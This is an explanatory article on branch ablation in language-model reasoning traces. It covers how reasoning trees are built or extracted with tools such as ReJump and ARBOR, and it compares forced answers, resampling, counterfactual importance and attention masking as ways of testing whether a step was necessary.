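# Removing branches from language-model reasoning: ablation methods and what they show about necessity

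## What is a reasoning tree, and what does removing a branch mean?

Branch ablation is a method for studying how language models reason. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and many current models write out their working at length before they answer. This working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, often contains several attempts at the same problem, some of which the model drops along the way. In an ablation, an experimenter removes, blocks or replaces part of a system and observes what changes. In a branch ablation, the experimenter does this to one of these attempts, or a piece of one, and usually checks whether the final answer changes.

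However, researchers use "tree" for several different objects, and "removing a branch" is a different operation in each. A small arithmetic puzzle shows the differences.

### A trace from the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player receives four numbers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to make 24. Suppose the numbers are 3, 11, 11 and 12. A short trace, written here for illustration, might run:

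1. 11 + 11 = 22, which leaves 3, 12 and 22.
2. 12 / 3 = 4, which leaves 4 and 22.
3. 22 + 4 = 26, which is too high.
4. Go back to 3, 11, 11 and 12.
5. 11 / 11 = 1, which leaves 1, 3 and 12.
6. 3 − 1 = 2, which leaves 2 and 12.
7. 2 × 12 = 24.

Each line is a step. In ordinary prose traces, a step is usually a sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences because single tokens are too small to express a thought and paragraphs tend to combine several.

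The reasoning tree has the four starting numbers at its root. Every other node is an intermediate result, and an edge joins each result to the one it builds on. Step 4 adds no node because it only returns to the root. A branch is a node and everything derived from it, so two branches leave the root here, one beginning with 11 + 11 and the other with 11 / 11. The first is an abandoned branch. Abandoning it was correct, because no combination of 3, 12 and 22 makes 24, but models also abandon branches that could have succeeded.

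Real traces differ considerably in shape. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drew trees of three models' reasoning about these same four numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini Beta followed a single path to the answer, while DeepSeek-R1 tried several paths and backtracked between them. All three gave the same final answer.

A model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so if an experimenter cuts the trace after step 4 and lets the model continue, it may write a different step 5. A continuation from the cut to a final answer is called a rollout. Resampling means drawing many rollouts from the same cut to estimate how often the model reaches each answer. Bogdan and colleagues drew 100 rollouts for each sentence.

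### How large is a small tree?

The rules of the game define a tree before any model has written a word: the tree of all legal sequences of operations. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, give the number of moves open at each point as the number of pairs times the four operations. Their task was Countdown, a version of the game in which the target number varies. Four numbers form six pairs, which makes 24 possible first moves. Each of these leaves three numbers, with three pairs and 12 moves, and the last two numbers allow four. The number of complete sequences is therefore

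(6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4) = 1,152,

which is also the figure that Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, give for Countdown with four numbers. Counting the root and all the intermediate nodes, the tree has 1 + 24 + 288 + 1,152 = 1,465 nodes. The trace above visits seven of them.

The total depends on what is counted. Four results per pair includes one for subtraction and one for division, which fits the Countdown rules in *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), where only the smaller number can be subtracted from the larger. If both orders of subtraction and division count, each pair has six results and the total rises to 3,888. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) counts written expressions instead, so 3 + 12 and 12 + 3 are different items. Its formula for n numbers is n! × Catalan(n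 − 1) × 4^(n − 1), where the Catalan number is the number of ways to place the parentheses. This gives 7,680 expressions for four numbers and 30,965,760 for six.

On the first count, removing the branch that begins with 11 + 11 takes away 12 × 4 = 48 of the 1,152 sequences, or one in 24. Some states containing the number 22 remain, because a player can still divide 12 by 3 first and then add the elevens, which gives the same pair, 4 and 22. To remove a result from the tree, an experimenter has to remove every branch that produces it.

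### Three trees, three kinds of removal

In some experiments, an outside program builds the tree. The best-known example is Tree of Thoughts (2023). At each node, the program prompts the model for candidate next steps, prompts it again to rate how promising the resulting states are, and selects which of them to expand. With GPT-4, the method solved 74 percent of a set of Game of 24 problems, compared with 4 percent for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

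Removal is exact in a tree of this kind. The program records every node and can block one by not expanding it, so the model never receives a prompt containing that state. With 3, 11, 11 and 12, the only way to make 24 is 12 × (3 − 11 / 11). If the program blocks the node 11 / 11 = 1, no search over the remaining tree can succeed, however good the model is.

Exact removal can still have side effects. In the comparison reported by Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Tree of Thoughts carried five states forward at a time. If an experimenter blocks one of the five, the program has room for a state it would otherwise have dropped, so the search changes in two ways at once. Branches may also share text. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained a model to write out the branching structure itself, with special markers for live branches, dead ends and goals. The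 text for each node depends on its ancestors and the siblings written before it, but not on unrelated subtrees. Deleting everything below a node therefore leaves the input to other branches unchanged, while deleting the node itself changes what the model reads when it writes later siblings.

Most reasoning models work without an outside program. They write one continuous text, and researchers reconstruct a tree from it afterwards, usually with the help of a second language model. The result covers only what the model wrote down. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, reconstructed such trees for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found that its Game of 24 traces form a shallow fan: one combination after another, each tried from the same starting numbers. (They reserve "branch" for the subtree below a hypothesis, which is slightly narrower than the usage here.)

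Sometimes the tree is known in advance. Gandhi and colleagues trained a model on searches that a conventional program had carried out and then written out as text, including the dead ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses this format for a small example, making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The program tries 2 × 5 and 2 × 3, backs out of both, and then finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. Every node has its own line, so a reader can recover the tree directly from the text. Free prose may not separate the nodes this way, so a tree reconstructed from it is partly the reader's interpretation.

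To remove a branch from a reconstructed tree, an experimenter edits the text of the reasoning trace. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) does this with traces in which a model chooses a move in a two-player game. The largest edit removes the final decision, every paragraph in the chosen move's branch, and every comparison paragraph that mentions that move. The model then chooses again from the remaining text. Further versions restore the paragraphs that deal only with the model's own first moves, and then those that deal only with the opponent's replies. The experimenters discarded any edit that would have removed more than 85 percent of the trace.

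Text is harder to cut than a program's records. A paragraph that compares two moves belongs to two branches, so deleting it to remove one damages the other. Each new token in a continuous trace also depends on all the earlier ones, so even a cut that removes only one branch changes the input to everything after it. The model can also generate the deleted reasoning again. If an experimenter deletes steps 5 to 7 from the example and lets the model continue from step 4, it can still write 11 / 11 = 1.

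A third tree contains all the texts the model could have written. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes a text as one path among all possible paths, and looks for single tokens where the paths diverge towards different outcomes. In Azarmehr and colleagues' formal version of this idea, each state is a partial text, the model supplies the probabilities of moving to the next state, and going back to an earlier state opens a new branch. An ordinary chain of thought is then a single path through the tree, and sampling k separate answers gives k paths that share only the root.

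*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this tree is far too large to write down. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences. If the model had two plausible choices at each sentence, there would be more than 10^43 possible texts, compared with 1,152 sequences of moves in the game. Researchers can therefore only sample from the tree. *Forking Fast* (2026), for instance, takes every alternative token with a probability of at least 5 percent at a given position, samples several continuations from each, and weights the branches by the probabilities of their first tokens.

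Here an experimenter removes a branch by excluding some continuations from the count. Suppose we sample 100 rollouts from the end of step 4 (the numbers are invented). Thirty begin with 11 / 11, and 27 of those reach 24. The other 70 begin with something else, and 35 of them reach 24 after trying 11 / 11 later. The overall success rate is 62 percent. The rate is 50 percent among rollouts that do not begin with 11 / 11. It is zero among those that never include 11 / 11, because no other solution exists.

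Published measures differ in the same way. Bogdan and colleagues compare the original step with rollouts whose next sentence has a different meaning, judged by a numerical measure of sentence similarity. Macar and colleagues add a stricter version, which also excludes every rollout in which the removed content returns later. Both measures use only text that the model produced itself. This is an advantage over many hand edits, which insert text the model would not plausibly have written at that point. Macar and colleagues call such edits off-policy. However, some branches are hard to remove using only the model's own text. If nearly every rollout returns to 11 / 11, very few remain to count.

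### Removing a rule instead of a branch

Some experiments that look like branch removal actually remove part of the search procedure. Gandhi and colleagues include pruning and backtracking among the usual components of search. Pruning discards states or subtrees that seem unlikely to lead to a solution. Backtracking moves the search from one explored node to another and continues from there. Removing either rule may change how the search treats every branch, even though the experimenter has not singled out any of them.

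The Tree of Thoughts experiments of 2023 included an early ablation of this sort, on crosswords of five rows and five columns. The program filled in one clue at a time and went as deep as it could. After each word it asked GPT-4 whether the remaining clues still had possible answers. If GPT-4 judged a clue impossible, the program pruned that subtree and backtracked. Over 20 puzzles the results were:

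| Version of the search | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| Without pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| Without backtracking | 20% | 1 of 20 |

Both rules helped on average. With only 20 puzzles, the difference between four solved and one is weak evidence, and the share of correct words is a better guide. Without pruning, the search found the full solution to four puzzles, though the program chose it as its output for only one. The full method had failed to solve three of those four, so GPT-4 had evidently labeled some good branches impossible. A rule can improve the average result and still cut off a branch needed to solve a particular puzzle, so the table doesn't show whether any given word in a solved crossword mattered.

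Researchers can also remove branches from the training data. Qin and colleagues cut the dead ends out of search traces for Countdown and trained a separate model on the solution paths alone. Comparing this model with one trained on the full traces shows what each learned from its data, but not what either would do if an experimenter removed a branch from one of its own traces.

### What removal is meant to find out

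Researchers remove branches in order to answer two questions. What did this answer depend on? And how does the model work?

In the example, the first question is whether the model would still have given 24 without the attempt that began with 11 + 11, or without the line 11 / 11 = 1. All three kinds of removal bear on it directly, since each compares answers with and without the branch, although they can disagree about the same branch, as the invented rollouts did. (Whether a branch is needed for one particular solution or for all of them is a further distinction.)

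The second question is about the computation inside the network. For example, the model may have used the 1 written in step 5 to work out step 6, or it may have already arrived at 12 × 2 before writing either line. Removing step 5 could change the answer in either case, so a changed answer alone doesn't show which happened.

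## How is a tree recovered from a model's written reasoning?

Before an experimenter can remove a branch from a written trace, someone has to decide which sentences belong to it. If they choose the wrong sentences, the experiment measures the effect of removing something other than the intended branch.

### One trace, two sets of branches

Suppose a model has to find the radius of the largest circle that fits inside a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. The radius equals the triangle's area divided by half its perimeter. A short trace, again written for illustration, might run:

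1. The sides add up to 42, so half the perimeter is 21.
2. By Heron's formula, the area is √(21 × 8 × 7 × 6).
3. That is awkward to work out by hand.
4. Wait, the height might be easier. The height onto the side of 14 divides it into 5 and 9, so the height is 12.
5. The area is 14 × 12 / 2 = 84.
6. The radius is 84 / 21 = 4.

One careful reader might cut the trace at "Wait", where the model changes its approach, making steps 1 to 3 an abandoned branch and steps 4 to 6 a successful one. Another might give every intermediate result its own node. Half the perimeter would then be a separate node, and the abandoned branch would contain only steps 2 and 3.

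Both readings are defensible, but they lead to different removals. Deleting steps 1 to 3 removes the number 21, which is half the perimeter, so the model has to recalculate it before it can finish. Deleting only steps 2 and 3 leaves the number in the text. If the model made a mistake when recalculating it, the abandoned attempt would look important under the first deletion but irrelevant under the second.

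### LCoT2Tree: cutting at cue words

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, cut traces at words such as "Wait". Their tool, LCoT2Tree, relies on a language model, DeepSeek-V3, and works in five stages:

1. The language model condenses the trace into a numbered sketch of its main steps.
2. The tool splits the trace at phrases that tend to signal a change of direction, including "Alternatively" and "Let me verify". Each piece is called a thought.
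3. The language model matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. The language model labels each thought as a continuation of the previous one, an exploration of something new, a backtrack or a verification.
5. The tool places the thoughts in a tree. If a thought matches a later sketch step than the newest node does, it goes below that node. Otherwise the tool goes back to the most recent node one sketch step above the thought and starts a new branch there.

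A thought's position therefore reflects how far along the solution it is, not which earlier result it uses. In the triangle example, suppose the sketch lists half the perimeter, the height, the area and the radius, in that order. The text before "Wait" is one thought. If the language model matches that text only to half the perimeter, the height goes directly below half the perimeter, and the tree is a single chain with no abandoned branch. If it also matches the unfinished Heron calculation to the area, the height starts a new branch below half the perimeter.

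The prompts make this kind of ambiguity likely. The sketch is supposed to leave out backtracking and errors, so an abandoned attempt may have no step of its own in it. Yet the matching prompt requires almost every thought to match some step.

Jiang and colleagues tested the trees by training a classifier on them to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Averaged over five models, it was 5.63 percentage points more accurate than a classifier that used only response length, so the trees evidently carry some information about correctness. However, the classifier also received running token counts and the number of nodes at each depth, so it could do well even if many edges were in the wrong place.

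### ReJump: separating structure from order

ReJump, a method from Zeng and colleagues, represents a reasoning trace in two layers. In the tree layer, each node is a partial solution and each edge leads from a prerequisite to the result that needs it. The jump layer lists the order in which the trace visits these nodes and labels each move as calculation, verification or backtracking. If a model returns to an earlier result to check it, ReJump adds a move but no new branch. An experimenter can then delete the check and still count the result as present.

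Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, extracts both layers. It first lists the nodes, with each node's subproblem, parent and result. It then uses this list and the trace to write out the moves. For MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the prompt asks for a new branch only where the reasoning model drops one approach and starts another. Steps within an attempt must form a chain in the order written, even when they are mathematically independent.

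The last instruction, to remove a step "and everything derived from it", fits poorly with the definition of an edge. If a model works out half the perimeter and then the height in a single attempt, the tree places the height below half the perimeter even though the height doesn't depend on it. Removing the half-perimeter step under this instruction would then remove the height too.

In one of two checks on the extraction, Zeng and colleagues constructed 82 trees of four to 20 nodes for the Game of 24, had Gemini write a trace for each, and corrected the traces by hand. The extracted trees had an average similarity of 0.943 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match, and the extracted moves averaged 0.940. The tree score counts missing and extra nodes but ignores what the nodes contain, so a tree with two results swapped could still score 1. Gemini both wrote the traces and extracted the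 trees, which probably made extraction easier than on an ordinary trace.

In the check on MATH-500, people inspected trees extracted from real traces. They judged the first attempt correct for 81 percent of traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 80 percent from QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. When the extractor made three attempts, at least one was correct for 90 percent of the DeepSeek-R1 traces and 94 percent of the QwQ-32B traces, but a researcher would still need an inspector to know which one.

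### Asking a language model for the graph

A simpler approach is to give a language model the numbered steps and ask which depend on which. The prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) defines a step as dependent on an earlier one if it uses the earlier step's conclusion as a premise. The model gives each link a confidence score and leaves out links that score below 0.3. A step can have several parents, so step 6 in the triangle trace can depend on both step 1 and step 5.

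*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to assign every pair of steps a type of dependency and a strength from 0 to 10. A trace of 50 steps therefore needs 1,225 judgments. The published comparison with GPT-5 Mini found 91.5 percent agreement on one model's traces, but it tested where the steps begin and end, not the dependencies between them.

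The instructions can also determine which branches appear in the tree. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), which diagnoses errors in multilingual mathematics, instructs its extractor to leave verification and alternative solutions out of a graph. This keeps the main calculation clear, but the graph could then omit the Heron attempt, which would leave no branch to ablate.

Evidence on whether people agree about these graphs is mixed. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), four of the paper's authors annotated traces by hand, two to a trace, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They most often disagreed over whether a sentence was reasoning or something else, such as planning, which often led them to label the edges differently too. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), agreement on 25 traces was 92.6 percent between people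 and 95.7 percent between people and a language model, but an expert had already revised the model's prompts until its labels matched the expert's own reading.

Exact edges can be much harder to recover. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) compared automatically produced graphs of errors in 100 AI agent traces with graphs that experts had agreed on. Agreement was only 20.1 and 36.2 percent for links marked as causing or contributing to a later error. These figures don't transfer directly to mathematical derivations, but they suggest that good agreement about what each step does doesn't guarantee agreement about which earlier step led to it. Branch removal depends on identifying that earlier step.

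### ARBOR: labels first, then a tree

ARBOR, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, uses the language model for a narrower task. The model, called the parser, assigns each step one of seven operations and writes the step's content in a fixed format. An ordinary program, called the engine, builds the tree, including all its edges.

| Operation | What the engine does |
|---|---|
| Derive | Adds a result below the node it depends on |
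| Assume | Opens a branch for a hypothesis |
| Verify | Records the outcome of a check on an existing node |
| Prune | Closes a node and everything below it |
| Confirm | Marks a node as the answer |
| Restate | Records that the model repeated a result |
| Meta | Nothing (for remarks such as "Let me think") |

The fixed format removes differences in wording. In a logic puzzle, "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same entry. The parser, Qwen3.8-27B, labels 15 steps at a time, with the previous 15 as context. It labels each step five times, and the majority label is used.

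For each step, the engine must find the node that the step refers to. It looks first for an explicit reference, such as a named expression. If there is none, it searches near the current position, gives priority to nodes whose content matches the step, and discards any whose state is incompatible with the step. If a derivation refers to nothing earlier, the engine places it below the current node.

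Li and colleagues give examples from the Game of 24. With 2, 2, 3 and 3, the model rejected (3 × 2) × (3 + 2) = 30 and three steps later tried (2 × 3) × (2 + 3) = 30. The engine assigned both attempts to one node and recorded a repetition. In another trace, the model tried to make 44/3 from 4 and 9. Later, after a remark about trying "another angle", it multiplied 9 by 4, and the engine attached the product to the root. A reader could reasonably have attached it to the earlier attempt with the same two numbers. The engine always builds the same tree from the same labels, so the result is reproducible, but that doesn't determine which placement is right in cases like this one.

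The engine also checks whether a correct solution is still reachable from each node. For the Game of 24, it does the arithmetic on the remaining numbers. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it uses the puzzle's unique solution. For PlanBench, a set of planning problems, it runs a planner from the current state. Other checks determine whether a derived result follows from what the model has established and whether a final answer is correct.

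The reachability check lets the engine distinguish a justified change of direction from a premature one. Given 1, 7, 8 and 12, the model considered making 24 as 12 × 2 but moved on to 12 − 8 before it had found a way to make the 2. Since 8 − 7 + 1 = 2, the branch could still have reached 24, so the engine recorded a premature abandonment. This shows that a solution was available on the branch, but not that the model would have found it by continuing.

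### How accurate is ARBOR?

Li and colleagues report parser accuracy of 0.89 or above on all three tasks. This figure uses a tolerant standard, which accepts certain mismatched labels when the content agrees and the difference is one that the engine can ignore or the parser had too little context to settle. Stricter measures give lower results:

| Task | Tolerant standard | Exact label | Exact content |
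|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | 0.893 | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.937 | 0.901 | 0.784 |
| Game of 24 | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.848 |

The content score matters because the engine uses content to decide where a step belongs. Even at the tolerant standard's accuracy of 0.951, all the labels in a 20-step branch would be right only about 37 percent of the time if errors were independent. Many of those errors would be harmless, however.

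Li and colleagues developed the parser on the same 40 traces per task that they used to score it, so these scores may be somewhat too high. A review on unseen traces is still in progress. To check the engine, they had language models work out a sample of placements from the raw text alone, and people ruled on every disagreement. They used the rulings to test later versions of the engine, but they don't report an agreement rate for the edges.

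They also asked four language-model researchers to judge steps that ARBOR had flagged as reasoning failures. The researchers confirmed 64 percent of the repetitions, 78 percent of the unsupported deductions and 77 percent of the cases in which the model kept searching after finding a correct solution. They confirmed only 14 of the 44 cases of premature abandonment, or 32 percent. Flagging words that signal a switch did slightly worse, at 27 percent.

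Part of the difficulty is that the text often doesn't show whether a branch could still succeed. The reviewers could not decide on 11 of the abandonment cases. After seeing ARBOR's path to the node and the result of its reachability check, they settled nine and agreed with the check on seven of those. This only weakly supports the check, because they had already seen its result. On this evidence, an experimenter using ARBOR's flags to choose prematurely abandoned branches would often remove branches that don't fit that description.

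ARBOR is also limited to problems with checkable answers and a finite search space. For a mathematical proof, for example, there is no simple way to compute whether an unfinished line of argument could still succeed. Li and colleagues have validated ARBOR only on the Qwen3 family of models.

### When a later branch uses an earlier result

Step 6 of the triangle trace divides the area, 84, by half the perimeter, 21, to get the radius. The 84 comes from step 5, but the 21 comes from step 1, before the model abandoned Heron's formula. The model doesn't mention where it got the 21. A tree allows each node only one parent, so if the radius is attached to the area, it can't also be attached to half the perimeter. The 21 then seems to be used only in the abandoned attempt, and cutting that attempt also removes an input to the answer.

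The full structure is a directed acyclic graph. A node can have several parents, so branches can overlap, but no chain of dependencies leads back to its start. Removing the value for half the perimeter and everything derived from it takes out the Heron calculation and the radius, but leaves the height and the area. To remove only the Heron attempt, the experimenter has to keep every result that a surviving step uses, which here means step 1.

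Shared nodes also arise in the Game of 24, where different orders of operations can lead to the same state, as with the pair 4 and 22 earlier. ReJump merges identical states into one node with one parent, so if a trace contains two routes to a state, the tree records only one of them. An experimenter who cuts the recorded route may believe the state is gone while the text still contains the other route.

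Repetition causes a similar problem in the text itself, because deleting one passage would leave the same result available elsewhere. When Qwen3-8B derived a result again in the Game of 24, the earlier version was typically 70 steps back. According to ARBOR, later work built on the original in 67 percent of these cases and on the copy in 3 percent. The model also resumed work inside branches it had closed, and 96.5 percent of the time the text did not mark the return.

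### Do the edges match what the model used?

Researchers check these methods by comparing the trees with people's readings, constructed answer keys, other models' output or the correctness of the final answer. None of these checks tests whether the model used an earlier result when it wrote a later one. Li and colleagues say that their labels are not ground truth about why a model reasons as it does.

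In the triangle trace, a reader would draw an edge from step 1 to step 6. But the model might have computed 21 again from the three sides in the question, or remembered that this well-known triangle has an inner circle of radius 4. The text would be the same either way. The tree could also lack an edge that matters. Heron's expression equals 84, so the model may have obtained the area from step 2 internally and written the height calculation afterwards.

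A step cannot depend on words that the model had not yet written, so *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* restricts edges to earlier-to-later pairs. Every earlier step is still a candidate, and testing a particular edge requires an intervention, such as blocking the model's attention to the earlier step or changing its content. For instance, an experimenter could change the 21 in step 1 to 20, keep steps 2 to 5 as they are, and let the model write step 6. If it wrote 84 / 20, it would have taken the number from step 1. If it still wrote 84 / 21, it might have recomputed the number, copied it from Heron's formula in step 2, or noticed the error.

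## What are the ways to remove a step, and what does each one measure?

After deciding which sentences make up a step, a researcher can remove it in several ways. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same sentence, mainly because they treat the text after it differently.

A trace published by Bogdan and colleagues is a good test case. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was asked how many bits (binary digits) the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. It first used a shortcut, multiplying five hexadecimal digits by four bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model introduced another method, converting the number to decimal and counting the bits from there. It reached 419,430 in sentence 32 and 19 bits in sentence 41, then flagged the conflict with its earlier answer and repeated the conversion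 as a check.

Sentence 13 proposes a plan and calculates nothing, while sentence 32 completes a calculation. An experimenter could remove either one in five ways:

| Operation | Text after the step | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Force an answer at once | The model never writes it | How much of the answer is already available? |
| Delete the step and keep the rest | It stays as it was | Can the rest of the trace support the answer without these words? |
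| Cut the trace and regenerate | The model writes it again | Does adding the step change where the reasoning is likely to end? |
| Replace the step and regenerate | The model writes it again, after a different step | Would a different step have led to a different answer? |
| Hide the step from attention | It usually stays as it was | Which later words draw directly on the step? |

### Forcing an answer at once

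The simplest test interrupts the model and makes it answer. Bogdan and colleagues stopped the trace at each sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and the start of an answer box, and sampled 100 answers each time. They compared the answers drawn just before a sentence with those drawn just after it.

Calculations changed the answers most on this test, as expected, since a model that has just written "19 bits" can repeat it. Sentence 13, a suggestion to convert to decimal, scored zero because the model had to answer before doing the conversion.

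The same problem affects any early step whose benefit comes late. If the answer depends on a sentence that the model usually writes near the end, forced answers will be poor at every point before that sentence, and the steps that led to it will look useless. Forced answering measures how well the model can answer from the text so far, so it is better for finding when an answer becomes available than for finding which steps produced it.

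### Deleting the step and keeping the rest

Alternatively, an experimenter can delete sentence 32, leave every other sentence in place and ask for the answer. But the later text still contains the deleted result. Sentence 33 repeats 419,430, sentence 35 takes its logarithm, and sentence 41 gives the answer, 19, which a model could copy without calculating anything.

Sentence 13 is no easier to remove this way. The next sentence begins "Let's try that approach", and the whole conversion follows, so the plan is still obvious from the steps that carry it out.

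An unchanged answer therefore shows that the remaining text is enough to support it. This is useful for shortening a finished trace, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would have found the answer without the step. To test that, the experimenter must also delete everything that depends on the step or discard all the later text. The study of two-player game traces described earlier deleted the dependent text, a method that is only as reliable as the dependency graph it uses.

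### Cutting the trace and regenerating

Resampling discards the later text. The experimenter draws one set of rollouts from just before sentence 13 and another from just after it, and compares the final answers. Unlike forcing an answer, this lets the model carry out a plan or recover without one. In the example, expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model settled on 20 bits, and rose sharply at sentence 13.

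The comparison here is with whatever the model would usually have written at that point. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, make this explicit by borrowing a quantity called advantage from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability of reaching a given answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after the step is added. A positive advantage means the step made the answer more likely.

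The probabilities at each step were estimated from 50 rollouts. In one geometry trace, two sentences both began "Alternatively, maybe" and raised the possibility of a mistake. The one that questioned the coordinates of a particular point raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52 to 94 percent, while the other made no difference. Few steps have effects as large as the first. For Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, only 1.8 percent of steps in one set of mathematics problems changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points with enough certainty to count.

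However, a step can score near zero either because it was useless or because it was so predictable that the model would have written it anyway. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in its reasoning. Working out one part of the expression may be logically necessary and still have zero advantage. Sentence 32 is probably similar, because the model has little left to decide once it has written 419,424 and only 6 remains to be added.

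### Replacing the step with something different

To test what a different step would have led to, the experimenter has to check that the replacement differs in meaning, not just in wording. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. One of them, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", restates the same plan, and it led to the correct answer. Counting that rollout as a case without the plan would make sentence 13 look less important than it was. Three of the other four replacements led to wrong answers, including one that started converting the digits to binary one at a time.

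Their measure, counterfactual importance, filters out replacements that are too similar to the original:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Sᵢ is the original sentence and Tᵢ is the sentence the model writes in its place. A′ is the final answer after a replacement, A is the final answer when Sᵢ stays, and ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as answers that are common in the first become rare in the second. For distributions P and Q it is

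D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)],

summed over the possible answers a.

In an invented example, 80 percent of rollouts reach 19 bits and 20 percent reach 20 when sentence 13 stays. When a different sentence replaces it, 30 percent reach 19 and 70 percent reach 20. The importance of sentence 13 is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

Du and colleagues object that KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. If 20 percent of rollouts were correct with the sentence and 70 percent were correct after it was replaced, the score would again be 0.58. They also object that changes among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. Suppose half the rollouts are correct with or without the sentence. With it, 40 percent of all rollouts answer 20 bits and 10 percent answer 21 bits, and without it those shares are reversed. The score is 0.42, even though accuracy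 hasn't changed. The change in accuracy is therefore also needed to tell whether a step helped.

The filter uses a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector, and counts two sentences as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median for pairs of original and replacement sentences in the data. This works reasonably well for plans, which tend to use different words when they differ in substance. It may work less well for arithmetic, because one wrong digit barely changes the wording of a sentence.

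Some experiments replace a step with text supplied by the experimenter. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) swaps a step for a corrupted or incompatible version and regenerates the rest of the trace, over ten questions. A step scores highly if a trace that originally succeeded repeatedly fails after the swap. This tests whether the model detects and corrects an error, which isn't quite the same as testing whether it could succeed without the step.

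The choice of error matters too. If an experimenter changed 419,430 to 419,340 in the bit-counting trace, the answer would remain 19 whether or not the model used the number, because both values lie between 2^18 and 2^19. Changing it to 619,430 would be a better test, since a model that relied on the number should then answer 20.

### Which kinds of sentence score highest?

Bogdan and colleagues applied counterfactual importance to ten competition problems from the MATH dataset. They chose problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. GPT-4o labeled every sentence by its function. They left out sentences after the point where more than 98 percent of rollouts gave the same answer.

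Sentences used to plan or manage uncertainty, for instance by expressing doubt or backtracking, scored higher than those used to recall facts or calculate. The pattern was the same in another 20 traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same problems. Calculations were the most common kind of sentence in the original traces, at 32.7 percent.

This is the reverse of the forced-answer result, but the two findings are compatible. A plan determines which calculation the model will do. Once the model has chosen to convert to decimal, that choice determines most of the arithmetic. A plan can therefore change the final answer without making the model any better able to give that answer if forced to respond immediately after the plan.

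Du and colleagues measured how often each kind of step had a consequential advantage for Qwen3-1.7B on two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. With thinking mode on, calculation and uncertainty management were most often consequential in correct responses, while with it off, uncertainty management and self-checking were.

Both studies therefore support the importance of doubt and backtracking, but only one ranks calculation low. The difference may come from the models, since a small model makes more arithmetic errors, which makes a correct calculation less predictable. It may also come from how the traces were divided. Du and colleagues split theirs at blank lines, so one step could contain both a plan and the calculation that followed.

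The original ranking may also be unreliable because its scores for calculations rest on fewer rollouts. Replacements for plans and expressions of doubt often differ in meaning from the sentence they replace, whereas calculations tend to come out the same way again. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements.

### Hiding the step from later text

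Language models of this kind use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens as they process each new one. An experimenter can leave sentence 32 in the text but prevent every later token from attending to it. *OBC-Prune* (2026) writes this as a change to the attention mask, which specifies the earlier tokens each token can use:

Ã[t, t′] = A[t, t′] × (1 − 1[a ≤ t′ ≤ b, t > b])

The step runs from token a to token b. The bracketed 1 equals one when t′ is inside the step and t comes after the step, and zero otherwise. This blocks attention from later tokens to the step and leaves everything else unchanged.

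The experimenter then runs the model over the original text with and without the mask and compares the probabilities it gives to each later token. Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention in every layer of the network and averaged the changes by sentence, which gave a score for each pair of earlier and later sentences. In the bit-counting trace, hiding sentence 12, where the model first raised a concern about leading zeros, strongly affected sentence 43, where it noted the conflicting answer of 19, and sentence 66, where it explained the conflict. Hiding sentence 32 affected the sentences where the model decided to check its conversion and later confirmed it.

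These scores measure direct effects, since all the text between the two sentences stays fixed. Resampling measures the total effect, including effects that pass through the sentences in between. Bogdan and colleagues also use resampling to score pairs of sentences. They take the probability that a sentence with a given meaning appears later when the step stays, and subtract the probability when a different sentence replaces the step. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

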